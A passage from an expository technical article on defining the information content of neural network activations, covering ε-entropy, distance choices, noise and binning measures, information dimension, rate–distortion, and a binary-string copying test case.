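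Conventions differ by factors of two. Clements defines the entropy using sets of diameter at most 2ε, which need no centres. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses balls of radius ε, and explains that the two versions agree if any points needed as centres can be added. The Encyclopedia's packing number counts balls of radius ε that don't overlap, so in ordinary space their centres must be more than 2ε apart, instead of more than ε. For a layer with thousands of units, a factor of two in distance can change the answer by thousands of bits.

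Kolmogorov wasn't thinking about neural networks. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he introduced ε-entropy to study whether functions of three or more variables are always compositions of functions of fewer variables, a question closely connected with the thirteenth problem on David Hilbert's famous list. He treated each function as a single point and took the distance between two functions to be the largest gap between their values. For functions of n variables with smoothness q (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate them), the ε-entropy grows like

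(1/ε)^(n/q).

At the same smoothness, functions of three variables need far more bits than functions of two when ε is small. Kolmogorov and Vitushkin used this difference to show that not all smooth functions of n variables are compositions of equally smooth functions of fewer variables. For q = 1 the formula gives (1/ε)^n, the same growth that Cheng and colleagues found in the number of bits for their three-unit networks.

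Without the smoothness condition, however, the number of variables constrains very little by itself, much like the number of units in a layer. This follows from a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, cited by Mao and Xu (2026) in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, that every continuous function of several variables is a combination of continuous functions of one variable.

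Mao and Xu also prove that the ε-entropy, rounded up to a whole number, is the smallest number of bits that is enough to describe any point of a set with an error of at most ε. A code with m bits has at most 2^m codewords, each standing for one point. If the error never exceeds ε, balls of radius ε around those points cover the set, so 2^m is at least N(ε). Conversely, any covering gives a code, because the balls can be numbered and each point described by the number of a ball that contains it. A code that only has to be accurate on average may need fewer bits.

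### The size of a cube

The ε-entropy of a cube is easy to work out under the maximum distance. Suppose a layer has d units and each activation can take any value in a range of length R, independently of the others. The activation vectors then fill a d-dimensional cube of side R. A ball of radius ε under the maximum distance is itself a cube, of side 2ε. Along each axis, R/2ε of these small cubes fit end to end, so (R/2ε)^d of them fill the large cube. No smaller number can work, because their total volume would be too small. The ε-entropy is therefore

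d · log₂(R/2ε) bits.

This is exact when R/2ε is a whole number. Otherwise, we round R/2ε up before taking the logarithm. With R = 1 and ε = 0.05, each unit contributes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so three units have a size of 9.97 bits and 4,096 units have a size of about 13,600 bits. The activations of those 4,096 units take up 65,536 bits in a 16-bit format.

Halving the tolerance adds one bit per unit. So does using the packing number instead of the covering number at the same tolerance. With ε = 0.05, each axis can hold 20 values more than ε apart, which gives log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits per unit. In a layer of 4,096 units, packing therefore gives 4,096 more bits than covering. A binned count with bins of width 2ε is never below the ε-entropy and never more than d bits above it, because each bin fits inside one ball and each ball overlaps at most two bins along each axis.

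The formula depends on the scale of the activations as well as their number. Mao and Xu note that a set of lower dimension can need more bits than one of higher dimension. At ε = 0.05, a single unit whose activation ranges from 0 to 200 needs log₂ 2,000 ≈ 10.97 bits, more than the three units with a range of 1 need together. As with differential entropy, doubling all the activations in a layer adds one bit per unit even if the output stays the same, so two networks are comparable only if ε is set sensibly relative to the scale of the activations in each.

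The small network's hidden activation vectors lie on a surface instead of filling a cube, so the number of balls needed to cover them grows roughly like (1/ε)² when ε is small, not (1/ε)³. Halving the tolerance therefore adds about two bits instead of three. The cube formula gives an upper limit for a layer whose activations stay within a known range.

The number of examples in a finite dataset sets another limit, because there can't be more distinct vectors than inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues' search for collisions amounts to a packing count. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, their 100,000 prompts all stay distinct at every tolerance up to about 0.6, which gives log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. This plateau reflects only the number of prompts. A plateau is informative only when it lies well below the logarithm of the number of inputs, as it did for the small network's output.

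### Which distance to use

The maximum distance made the cube easy to analyze, but researchers also use two other distances. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the average absolute difference is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the number of units. All three are equal when there is only one unit, but with many units, a change can be large by one measure and small by another.

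This table shows two ways an activation vector might change. In the first two rows, a single unit changes by 1 and the others stay the same. In the last two, every unit changes by 0.01.

| Change | Units | Maximum | Euclidean | Average absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit by 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One unit by 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Every unit by 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
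| Every unit by 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

In a layer of 10,000 units, changing one unit by 1 is as large by the Euclidean distance as changing every unit by 0.01. The single-unit change is a hundred times larger by the maximum distance and a hundred times smaller by the average distance. Its average distance is only 0.0001, so a unit can switch fully between 0 and 1 and stay within a tolerance of 0.001.

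These differences carry over to the sizes in bits. Take the cube of side 1 again, with 4,096 units and ε = 0.05. The maximum distance gives 3.32 bits per unit. For the other two distances, comparing the volume of the cube with the volume of a ball gives a lower bound. Under the Euclidean distance it is about

log₂(1/ε) + ½ log₂ d − 2.05 bits per unit,

which comes to 8.3 bits. The term ½ log₂ d means that each unit's share grows as the layer gets wider, because a fixed Euclidean tolerance allows less and less error per unit. Multiplying the tolerance by √d removes this growth. Under the average absolute difference, the size is between 1.9 and 3.32 bits per unit. It can't exceed the size under the maximum distance, because an average is never larger than the maximum. So at the same tolerance of 0.05, the same set of vectors has a size of at least 33,900 bits by one distance and at most 13,600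 by another.

The volume argument also gives upper bounds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *VC subgraph classes of functions. Packing and covering numbers*, a set of lecture notes, applies it to all vectors whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Choose as many of them as possible with every pair more than ε apart, and put a ball of radius ε/2 around each. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Dividing the volumes shows that there are at most

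((2 + ε)/ε)^d

of them. For ε = 0.1, this is 21^d, or about 4.4 bits per unit. The argument never uses the shape of the ball. A Euclidean ball measured by Euclidean distance has the same bound, and so does a cube of side 2 measured by the maximum distance. The large differences above arise because a cube is the natural shape for only one of the three distances.

For the smooth functions that Kolmogorov studied, the choice of distance matters less. Clements proved that their ε-entropy grows at the same rate whether distance is the largest gap between two functions or the average gap. His proof starts with functions made of many small bumps, each pointing up or down. Two functions that differ in one bump have a large maximum gap and a tiny average gap, like the vectors that differ in one unit. However, he shows that one can choose a large collection of these functions in which every pair differs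 in many bumps, so the average gaps are large enough too. The number of bits needed to identify a function in that collection is proportional to the number of bumps. The choice of distance can still change the number of bits by a constant factor, which matters when measuring how many bits a particular layer encodes.

High dimensions also widen the gap between covering and packing. Suppose 4,096 activations are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The Euclidean distance between two such vectors is about 26 and varies by only a few percent, while their distance from the centre of the cube is about 18.5. With 60,000 of these vectors and a tolerance of 20, every pair is more than 20 apart, so the packing number is 60,000, or 15.9 bits. One ball around the centre contains all of them, so the covering number is 1, or 0 bits. The inequality between the two counts still holds, but it allows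 a factor of two in the tolerance, which here is enough to go from keeping every vector distinct to merging them all. Activations in trained networks are much less random than this, so the effect should usually be milder, but it is still a good reason to report the size at several tolerances.

### An experiment with five-bit strings

In 2022, one team tried a distance-based count on trained networks during a research sprint at SERI MATS, a training programme in AI alignment. John Wentworth, who led the sprint, asked the teams to make precise an informal argument about compression. According to the argument, a network that reproduces its training data has to store the relevant information in its weights. If it compresses the data, it needs fewer weights, so more of them can vary without much increase in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. More settings of the weights then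 work, so training should be more likely to find a compressed solution. Wentworth wanted definitions that people could test on a trained network, extend to other systems such as biological ones, and use in a mathematical proof.

*Broad Basins and Data Compression* counts the directions in which a network's weights can move with almost no effect on the loss. The networks were small and were trained to output 1 exactly when two inputs differ. The team had expected most of the 150 training runs to reach the maximum number of free directions, but the most common number was slightly below it. This count measures freedom in the weights rather than the size of the activations, but it also needs a tolerance to define "almost no effect".

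The team that turned to activations wanted to know when two networks "do the same thing" internally. They started with the example of solving a Rubik's cube. Replacing a clockwise quarter turn with three anticlockwise ones leaves the method essentially unchanged, and the cube reaches the same state after the replacement. Starting from the yellow face instead of the white one also feels like the same method, but the cube passes through different states throughout. The team considered looking for simple translations between such methods, but settled for measuring how much information the layers of two networks share, which is easier.

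The team trained networks on the 32 binary strings of length five. In the simple task, the network had to return the string's first bit. In the complex task, it had to return a fixed bit that the team had picked at random for each string. The team expected networks to solve the simple task in many different ways, but the complex one only by something like a lookup table. Layers of different networks should therefore have more similar information content on the complex task. The team reported training 20 networks on each task, though some of their graphs show 200.

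Two activation vectors counted as the same if their average absolute difference was within 0.00001. From the resulting counts, the team calculated the entropy H of each layer and the mutual information I between pairs of layers, and combined them into an information ratio:

IR(x, y) = I(x; y) / H(x, y).

Here H(x, y) is the entropy of the two layers taken together. The ratio is 1 when each layer's activations determine the other's. If one layer keeps all 5 bits of the string and the other keeps only the first bit, they share 1 bit out of 5, so the ratio is 0.2.

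The formula relies on the identity H(x, y) = H(x) + H(y) − I(x; y), which a tolerance can break. Suppose two inputs give the same vector in layer x, but their vectors in an equally wide layer y have an average difference of 1.8ε. Layer y alone distinguishes the inputs. Joining the two layers into one long vector lowers the average difference to 0.9ε, so the inputs count as the same. By this measure, the two layers together would encode less than layer y alone. The team tried several measures and chose one that preserved the identity.

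To compare whole networks, they averaged the information ratio over all pairs of layers, one from each network. They weren't satisfied with this average, because a network could score as more similar to another network than to itself. For example, a network whose three layers keep 5, 5 and 1 bits of the string has an average ratio of 0.64 with itself, but 0.73 with a network that keeps all 5 bits in every layer.

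The results were inconclusive. The lowest mutual information between a layer and the input was lower for networks trained on the simple task, so these networks seemed able to discard more of the input. The lowest mutual information between the final layers of different networks was slightly higher for the complex task, as the team had expected. But the graphs for the complex task were messier, which the team thought might count against their theory. They took the results as evidence against the theory, and as stronger evidence that they had designed the experiment badly. The experiment tested the theory only indirectly, using the information in the layers as a proxy for what the theory was about and the two tasks as a proxy for its prediction.

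One member wrote afterwards that they hadn't understood the set-up well enough to separate evidence about the theory from the effects of details such as the tolerance. By exact counting, a layer typically keeps all 5 bits unless ReLU or rounding merges some inputs, so the team's measurements depended heavily on which vectors came within 0.00001 of each other. Another member noted that they had also chosen the loss at which a network counted as fully trained more or less at random, from values such as 0.001, 0.00001 and 0.0000001. If the loss is the mean squared error, even the strictest of these leaves a typical error of 0.0003 in the output, thirty times the tolerance. An output that should be 0 or 1 could then count as up to 32 states, or 5 bits, whereas a tolerance of 0.1 would give 1 bit.

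## Definitions based on noise and average error

Covering and packing numbers count a rare activation vector as much as a common one, whereas entropy weights each vector by how often it occurs. In the small network, a third output raised the size from 1 bit to 1.58. If that output occurs for one input in a thousand and the other two are equally likely, it adds only about 0.01 bits to the entropy. One can keep this weighting and still ignore small differences by adding noise to the activations, grouping them into bins and taking the entropy of the bins, or allowing a certain average error.

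### Adding noise

Let T be a layer's activation vector for a random input X, and let N be random noise that doesn't depend on X. The noise-based size is

I(X; T + N) = h(T + N) − h(N),

where h is differential entropy. Someone who knows the input knows T exactly, so only the noise remains uncertain, which gives the second term. That term is a fixed, finite number. The first is finite too, as long as the activations have finite variance, so the infinities of exact counting disappear. The arbitrary choice of units also disappears, because doubling the activations and the noise together adds the same amount to both terms. Doubling the activations alone still changes the size.

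The example unit's activations fall in two equally likely clusters, between 0 and 0.01 and between 1 and 1.01. Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides the position within a cluster but not which cluster the activation is in, so the size is 1 bit. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, much of the position can also be recovered, and the size is about 5.6 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues describe the measure as roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can be told apart at a given noise level.

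There is a simple formula for the most a noisy unit can carry. Among all distributions with variance v, the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy, ½ log₂(2πev). If the activation has variance P and the Gaussian noise has variance σ², the maximum is

½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)) − ½ log₂(2πeσ²) = ½ log₂(1 + S) bits,

where S = P/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. According to TU Berlin's *Chapter Summary*, part of a course on information theory, Gaussian noise is the worst case, so noise of another shape but the same variance leaves the maximum at least as high.

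The formula comes from the theory of communication over noisy channels. Shannon's *Communication in the Presence of Noise* treats signals as points in a space with many dimensions, which makes the formula a kind of packing count. In a layer of d units, noise typically moves a vector by about σ√d, so each vector becomes a fuzzy ball of that radius. All the noisy vectors lie in a larger ball of radius about √(d(P + σ²)). The ratio of the larger ball's volume to the smaller one's is (1 + S)^(d/2), and its logarithm is d times the formula above. Unlike the packing number, this count allows neighbouring balls to be confused occasionally.

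For 4,096 units and S = 100, the maximum is 4,096 × 3.33 ≈ 13,600 bits, about a fifth of the 65,536 bits the activations take up in a 16-bit format. The cube of side 1 gave almost the same number of bits at a tolerance of 0.05. In both cases an observer can distinguish about ten levels per unit.

At S = 100, the noise has a tenth of the activations' standard deviation, which is a lot. The rounding noise that Khatri measured in bfloat16 was nearer 1%. If we treat it as Gaussian, S is about 10,000 and the maximum is 6.64 bits per unit, or about 27,200 bits for the layer. This figure is rough, but it is based on noise that is actually present in the network.

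A layer reaches the maximum only if its activations are Gaussian and independent. Suppose instead that a thousand units always have the same Gaussian activation, each with its own independent noise at S = 100. Averaging them removes most of the noise, so together they carry ½ log₂(1 + 1,000 × 100) ≈ 8.3 bits, compared with 3.33 bits for a single unit and 3,329 bits for a thousand independent units. Redundant copies therefore add bits under this definition, which seems right only if the noise is real.

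Whether the noise belongs to the network also matters when comparing layers. Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 0.1, equally likely, and the next layer multiplies this by ten. If a researcher adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each layer just for the measurement, the first layer carries about 0.16 bits and the second almost exactly 1. The second layer appears to have created information, which no deterministic step can do, because the noise added to the first layer's activations was never passed on to the second.

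Goldfeld and colleagues avoid this by making the noise part of the network. They add it to every hidden unit during the forward pass, including in training, so each layer receives the noisy activations of the one before, and information can only decrease from layer to layer. In their tests, small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy, though the noisy network is strictly a different network from the original. Achille and colleagues add noise to the weights instead.

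The size is still hard to estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues point out that the number of samples a good estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of units. For a network whose widest hidden layer had ten units, their guarantee required four billion samples to get within about 1.2 bits, although four million were enough in practice. The number of examples also limits the result, as it limits a packing count. No dataset anyone could collect would be large enough to show that a layer carries 13,600 bits, so a figure of that size has to come from a formula and its assumptions.

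### Fine bins

Binning weights activations by frequency if one takes the entropy of the bins instead of counting the occupied ones. Suppose an activation has density p and the bins have width Δ. When Δ is small, p barely changes within a bin, so the bin at a has probability of about p(a)Δ. The entropy of the binned activation is then approximately

−Σ p(a)Δ log₂(p(a)Δ) = −Σ p(a)Δ log₂ p(a) − log₂ Δ · Σ p(a)Δ.

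As the bins shrink, the first sum on the right approaches the integral that defines h, and the last sum approaches the total probability, which is 1. The result is h − log₂ Δ, the approximation from the two-cluster example. *How Compressible are Innovation Processes?* (2017) shows that, for any bin width, adding log₂ Δ to the binned entropy gives exactly the differential entropy of a smoothed activation, whose density is flat within each bin, like a histogram. The approximation is therefore good whenever the histogram resembles the true density.

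Weak Gaussian noise N with standard deviation σ hardly changes the density of T, so h(T + N) is close to h(T), and the noise-based size of one unit is about h − log₂(4.13σ). Fine bins of width Δ therefore give about the same size as noise with a standard deviation of Δ/4.13.

For d units, the binned entropy is approximately h − d log₂ Δ. Halving the bin width adds d bits, one for each unit. *Typicality for stratified measures* (2022) credits this formula to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi and notes that Kolmogorov published similar ones in 1958. It requires the activation vectors to have a density in d-dimensional space, which in many layers they don't. Rényi's idea was to use the formula in reverse, and to define the dimension of any random vector by how fast its binned entropy grows:

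information dimension = limit of (binned entropy) / log₂(1/Δ) as Δ shrinks to zero.

Geiger and Koch (2017), in *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes*, list the main properties of the information dimension. If the binned entropy is finite, the dimension is 0 for a discrete variable and d for a vector with a density in d dimensions. A variable drawn from a density with probability ρ, and from a discrete distribution otherwise, has dimension ρ.

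If the small network's two inputs vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the first hidden unit is positive half the time and exactly zero otherwise, so it has dimension ½, as does the second. The third varies continuously and has dimension 1. The whole layer has dimension 2, which matches the growth of its covering number.

Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, use the information dimension in designing a network. They train image networks so that the activations, after ReLU, approach a chosen distribution with many exact zeros. Differential entropy breaks down there because of the zeros. For independent units with this distribution, they prove that the information dimension equals the expected number of nonzero activations. The binned entropy of one unit that is positive with probability ρ is approximately

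h₂(ρ) + ρ(h₊ − log₂ Δ),

where h₂(ρ) is the entropy of whether the unit is positive and h₊ is the differential entropy of its positive values. This has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' storage formula.

If each of 4,096 independent units is nonzero 7% of the time, as in the layers of Nemotron-H that Zhu and colleagues examined, the dimension is about 287. Halving the bin width then adds about 287 bits instead of 4,096. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) gives an equivalent definition based on the entropy of a number's successive digits. Each further binary digit of one of these activations adds only 0.07 bits on average. In Kuang and colleagues' networks, accuracy on a standard image classification test fell sharply only when more than about 95% of activations were zero.

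### Whether a slope can replace a size

Unlike a size, the information dimension needs no tolerance. Geiger and Koch show that multiplying all activations by a nonzero constant leaves it unchanged, and that a function that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor can't increase it. Layers with ReLU or tanh are such functions, so the dimension can only stay the same or fall as activations pass through them. The exact shape of the bins doesn't matter either. *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (2015) reports that Rényi's fixed grid gives the same dimension as a probabilistic version of ε-entropy, which allows other ways of dividing up the space.

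The dimension is the slope of a line, but the number of bits also depends on the line's height. An activation spread evenly between 0 and 1 has dimension 1, and so does one spread evenly between 0 and 0.001. With bins of width 0.01, the first has 6.6 bits, while the second has none if its range fits inside one bin. A unit with a million equally likely values has dimension 0 but can carry about 20 bits.

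The second problem, which is worse in practice, is that a finite dataset gives a finite number of activation vectors, so its dimension is exactly 0 in every layer of every network. The same is true for prompts of limited length. One can still measure the slope over bins wide enough that the binned entropy hasn't levelled off, and this slope may usefully describe how the activations spread out. But measuring it requires choosing a range of bin widths, which means choosing a tolerance again.

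### Permitting an average error

Suppose someone wants to write down a stand-in T̂ for each activation vector T, and the error may be large sometimes as long as it is small on average. The rate–distortion function is the fewest bits per vector that make this possible:

R(D) = the minimum of I(T; T̂) over all stand-ins whose average error is at most D.

The error can be any agreed measure, such as the absolute or squared difference. Codes can approach the minimum by encoding long runs of vectors together, but a code that encodes one vector at a time may need more bits.

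The ε-entropy, by contrast, requires every error to be at most ε. A code that meets this requirement also has an average error of at most ε, so R(ε) is never larger than the ε-entropy for the same measure of error, and it can be much smaller. The table compares three units: one whose output is spread evenly between 0 and 1, one that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one that outputs 0 for 99.9% of inputs and is otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 100.

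| Unit | ε-entropy, ε = 0.05 | Entropy of bins of width 0.1 | R(D), average absolute error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 1.9 to 2.3 bits |
| 0 or 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| Nearly always 0 | 9.97 bits | 0.02 bits | 0 bits |

In the second row, R(D) is below 1 bit because the stand-in may be wrong 5% of the time. In the last row, the stand-in can always be 0. This is wrong by 50 on average for one input in a thousand, so the overall average error is exactly 0.05.

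The choice between 0 and 9.97 bits for the last unit depends on how much a rare error matters. If the unit responds to one unusual word and the output depends on that response, R(D) leaves out the only thing the unit does. The ε-entropy includes it, but assigns a unit that is almost never active more bits than the other two combined. The binned entropy is a compromise, since it is small but still records every activation to within the width of a bin.

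For Gaussian activations and squared error, the average-error definition agrees with the noise-based one. It gives R(D) = ½ log₂(P/D) bits per unit for any D up to the variance P. An observer who sees the activation through noise can estimate it with an average squared error of P/(1 + S). Substituting this for D gives ½ log₂(1 + S), the same as the noise-based definition. Halving the typical error divides D by four, which adds one bit per unit, as halving the width of fine bins does. More generally, the information dimension determines how fast R(D) grows as the error shrinks. Geiger and Koch credit this result to Kawabata and Dembo, and extend it to sequences whose successive values depend on each other.

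### Embedding capacity

*Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning* (Pereg, 2026) applies channel capacity and rate–distortion theory to embeddings, here meaning the activation vectors of a network's last hidden layer. The theory concerns regression, where a network outputs a signal, such as a cleaned-up image, instead of a class.

Suppose an input has n symbols, such as pixels, and the embedding has q units with K possible values each. Pereg defines the representation rate as

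(q log₂ K) / n bits per input symbol.

One example is a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The images have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels of 8 bits each. An embedding of 128 units with about 31 usable bits per unit has a rate of 3.875 bits per pixel, so it can't give every possible image its own vector, though it may have enough vectors for all the images that look like digits. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels and an embedding of 1,024 units with 32 bits each, the rate is 128 bits per pixel. Pereg uses such cases to argue, correctly, that an embedding need not be a compressed version of its input.

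The basic theorem assumes that every input has its own correct output. If the representation rate is at least the input's entropy per symbol, then for long enough inputs some network has an error probability close to zero. If the rate is lower than that entropy, a network of any architecture almost always fails.

Pereg then gives the network only a noisy version Y of a clean signal X. The embedding capacity is the largest possible value of I(X; Y) per symbol, and it limits how many clean signals the network can reliably tell apart. For example, 1,000 equally likely signals with 50 equally likely noise patterns could produce 50,000 different inputs. Identifying the input would then take 15.6 bits, but if each input still identifies its signal, there are only log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits about the signal to recover. This noise affects the inputs, unlike the noise N in the earlier definition, which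 affects the activations.

The last step permits an average error D in the output, which lowers the required rate from the entropy to R(D). In the combined theorem, the number of bits per symbol that the embedding actually uses lies between what the permitted error requires and what the noisy input provides:

R(D) ≤ bits used per symbol < I(X; Y).

The paper has no experiments, and I(X; Y) is a doubtful upper limit for real networks. The limit requires that different embeddings always give different outputs, so that the embedding contains no information missing from the output. A typical deterministic network would give all 50,000 noisy inputs different embeddings, even if its outputs took only 1,000 values. The representation rate is the storage size divided by the length of the input, so it depends on the number format.

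The lower limit is more useful because it doesn't depend on the number format or on any tolerance for activations. If a network estimates a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an average absolute error of 0.05, its output and every earlier layer that the information can't bypass must carry at least 1.88 bits about that quantity. The activations may carry far more than this minimum.

### Information and geometry

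Adding noise or binning the activations makes mutual information depend on the distances between activation vectors, which exact mutual information does not. Critics object that the result mixes information with geometry. Suppose a unit in one network outputs 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the corresponding unit in another outputs 0 or 0.001. Both units determine the same bit exactly. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the first has a size of 1 bit and the second has practically none. Yet the two networks behave identically if the second network's next layer multiplies the activation by 1,000.

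The objection is correct about what these measures respond to. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binned entropy tracks how tightly the activation vectors cluster. Geiger reviewed the experiments in which layers seemed to lose information during training and found that the compression was often geometric, meaning that the vectors had moved closer together but the layer had not necessarily merged them.

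One reply is that geometry is part of what makes information usable. A later unit with weights of ordinary size can hardly react to a difference of 0.001, and rounding may erase it. Differential entropy describes the effect of squeezing precisely. If a reversible function g transforms the activations smoothly, then

h(g(T)) = h(T) + the average of log₂ |det J|,

where |det J| is the factor by which g expands volumes near each vector. Under weak fixed noise, the noise-based size changes by about the same amount. This makes the measures less arbitrary than the objection suggests.

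Still, closeness is an imperfect guide to what a later layer can use. A later layer can tell close activations apart if it has large weights, or if it normalises its input and so undoes the squeezing. Well-separated activations can also be hard to use. Amjad and Geiger describe a network whose output interleaves two classes along its range. Under sufficiently weak noise, the output would keep all its information about the class, but applying a single threshold to it would give none of that information.

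The other reply is that any account of a network needs a scale of precision anyway. Dmitry Vaintrob argues for this in his interpretability essay *Dmitry's Koan*. The frequencies of three- and four-word sequences account for most of a large language model's improvement over its untrained state, but they hardly explain the model. At the opposite extreme, an exact explanation of the network would have to include every accident of its training. A useful explanation lies somewhere in between and needs a stated level of precision.

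This answers the complaint that choosing a noise level or bin width is inherently arbitrary, but it doesn't justify measuring precision by distance between activations. Vaintrob proposes using the loss instead, by rerunning an interpretability experiment on a weaker version of the model, such as an earlier training checkpoint, whose loss matches the chosen precision. Measured by loss, a difference of 0.001 in one unit can matter more than a difference of 1 in another, whereas noise of equal strength in every unit always hides the smaller difference first.

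## The test case of copying a binary string

Copying is a good test for definitions of representational size because the right answer seems obvious. If a network must output exactly the 20-bit string it received, its hidden layer should encode 20 bits. Two hand-built networks, A and B, both copy every string perfectly, but measuring with a tolerance can give anywhere between 0 and 20 bits for either one.

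### Why the answer should be 20

Suppose all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings are equally likely, and information can reach the output only through one hidden layer. If two strings produce the same activation vector, they get the same output, which is wrong for at least one of them. A network that copies every string therefore needs 1,048,576 different activation vectors. With half as many, it could copy at most half the strings. A deterministic layer can't have more entropy than its input, so by exact counting the hidden layer of a perfect copier has exactly 20 bits of entropy.

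*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to models that read a string one token at a time and keep only a fixed-size memory. If the memory has S possible states and the strings consist of L random tokens from an alphabet of size D, the model can copy at most a fraction S/D^L of them. To copy half of all 20-bit strings, it needs at least 19 bits of memory.

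The argument fails if information can bypass the layer. A transformer, for example, can attend to the activations of earlier tokens. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that finds where its last few output tokens occur in the input, then outputs the token that follows them. This works as long as no run of that length occurs twice in the input. The transformer's width needs to grow only as the logarithm of the string's length, so no single activation vector has to hold the whole string, although the activations at all positions together do.

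### Two ways to hold the string

Network A has 20 hidden units, one for each bit. Its activation vector is the string itself, and each output unit copies one hidden unit.

Network B has a single hidden unit. If the bits are b₁, b₂ and so on up to b₂₀, its activation is

h = b₁/2 + b₂/4 + b₃/8 + … + b₂₀/2²⁰.

This is the string read as a binary fraction. A three-bit version would turn 101 into 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 = 0.625. With 20 bits, h runs from 0 to just under 1 in steps of 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than a millionth. The activations in both networks are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

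Mao and Xu describe a vector by keeping τ binary digits of each of its d components, which takes dτ bits. Ignoring signs, A needs one digit from each of 20 components and B needs 20 digits from one component, so both take 20 bits. We get this result only because we already knew how many digits to keep.

B closely resembles Marron's network, which packs several whole numbers into one unit. It also resembles the older N-bit encoder problem, in which a network has to reproduce an input with a single 1 among N positions after passing it through a narrow layer. *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem* (Kruglyak, 1990) shows that two hidden units are enough for any N. *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N* (Phatak et al., 1993) proves that two are also necessary when N is greater than 2.

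With two hidden units, the N activation vectors can lie on a circle, and a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. With one hidden unit, they lie on a line, where a single threshold can separate only an end point from the rest. *How to solve the N-bit encoder problem with just one hidden unit* (Stork and Allen, 1993) still solves the problem with one, but this requires a more elaborate way of reading the output than one threshold per output unit, such as picking the largest of the N outputs.

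Using one hidden unit requires large weights. Liang et al. (1995), in *How to Solve the N-Bit Encoder Problem with One Hidden Unit*, reduced the growth of the weights and thresholds from exponential in N to polynomial. Despite the problem's name, each input carries only log₂ N bits, because it has a single 1 among N positions. Growth that is polynomial in N is therefore still exponential in the number of bits the hidden unit has to carry. B has the same problem, because it must distinguish about a million states on one line.

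Would a trained network do anything like this? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider a milder version that packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.73 and y = 0.4, this gives t = 0.74, which stores x to one decimal place and leaves the remaining digits for y. B results from repeating this step with Z = 2, taking x to be one bit and y to be the packed remainder of the string.

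Rounding down requires a sudden jump, which networks can only approximate with a steep slope. Elhage and colleagues found that even with fairly gentle slopes and Z = 3, this packing reconstructs two random numbers with less squared error than storing one of them or their average. They still think large models are unlikely to use such schemes throughout, so B is more useful as a counterexample for testing definitions than as a guess about what training produces.

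### Reading the string back from one number

B's output layers have to recover 20 bits from h. The first bit is 1 exactly when h is at least 1/2. Two ReLUs can compute this:

b₁ = ReLU(2²⁰(h − 1/2) + 1) − ReLU(2²⁰(h − 1/2)).

The largest activation with a first bit of 0 is 1/2 − 2⁻²⁰, where both terms are 0. At 1/2 the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Above 1/2 both terms grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1. The difference rises from 0 to 1 entirely between two adjacent possible activations, so the rise never causes an error.

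The network then computes 2h − b₁, which removes the first bit and moves the second into its place. For the three-bit string 101, h = 0.625 gives a first bit of 1 and a remainder of 0.25. The remainder is below 1/2, so the second bit is 0. Doubling 0.25 gives 0.5, so the third bit is 1.

The formula multiplies differences in h by 2²⁰, or about a million. Any other decoder also needs a gain of this size, because neighbouring activations differ by only 2⁻²⁰ and at least one output has to change from 0 to 1 between them. In A, a change of 1 in the output requires a change of 1 in a hidden unit, so the gain is 1.

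A network can spread the gain over many layers to avoid very large weights. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) uses a triangle function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of its range and falls back to 0 over the second. Applying it i times produces a zigzag with 2^(i−1) peaks. The i-th bit of h is 0 if h is on a rising piece and 1 if it is on a falling one, which a network can check by comparing the zigzag's values at two nearby points. Each application only doubles small differences, but 20 applications multiply them by 2²⁰.

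*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives a similar construction for reading a run of bits from an n-bit whole number. It uses three layers per bit, at most five units per layer, and weights of up to n + 2 bits. A 20-bit string that one weighted sum can encode therefore takes 60 layers to decode. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) builds ReLU networks for converting a number to its binary digits and for converting the digits back.

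All this assumes that the computer stores h exactly. An n-bit string needs up to n significant binary digits, so the number format limits the length of the strings B can copy. The limit is 24 bits in float32, 11 in float16 and 8 in bfloat16, and it would be 53 in the 64-bit format. Each format has one more significant digit than it stores, because the leading digit of a nonzero number is normally 1 and needs no storage.

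The 20-bit version of B works in float32 but not in either 16-bit format. As *Brain Numbers* (2026) explains, one can convert float32 to bfloat16 simply by chopping off the last 16 bits. If h loses its digits this way, strings beginning with 1 keep their first 8 bits. Strings beginning with 01 keep 9, because the exponent records the leading zero, and strings beginning with 001 keep 10. Averaging over all strings gives

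8 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/4 + 10 × 1/8 + … ≈ 9 bits.

So 11 of the 20 bits disappear on average. A loses nothing, because every format can store 0 and 1 exactly.

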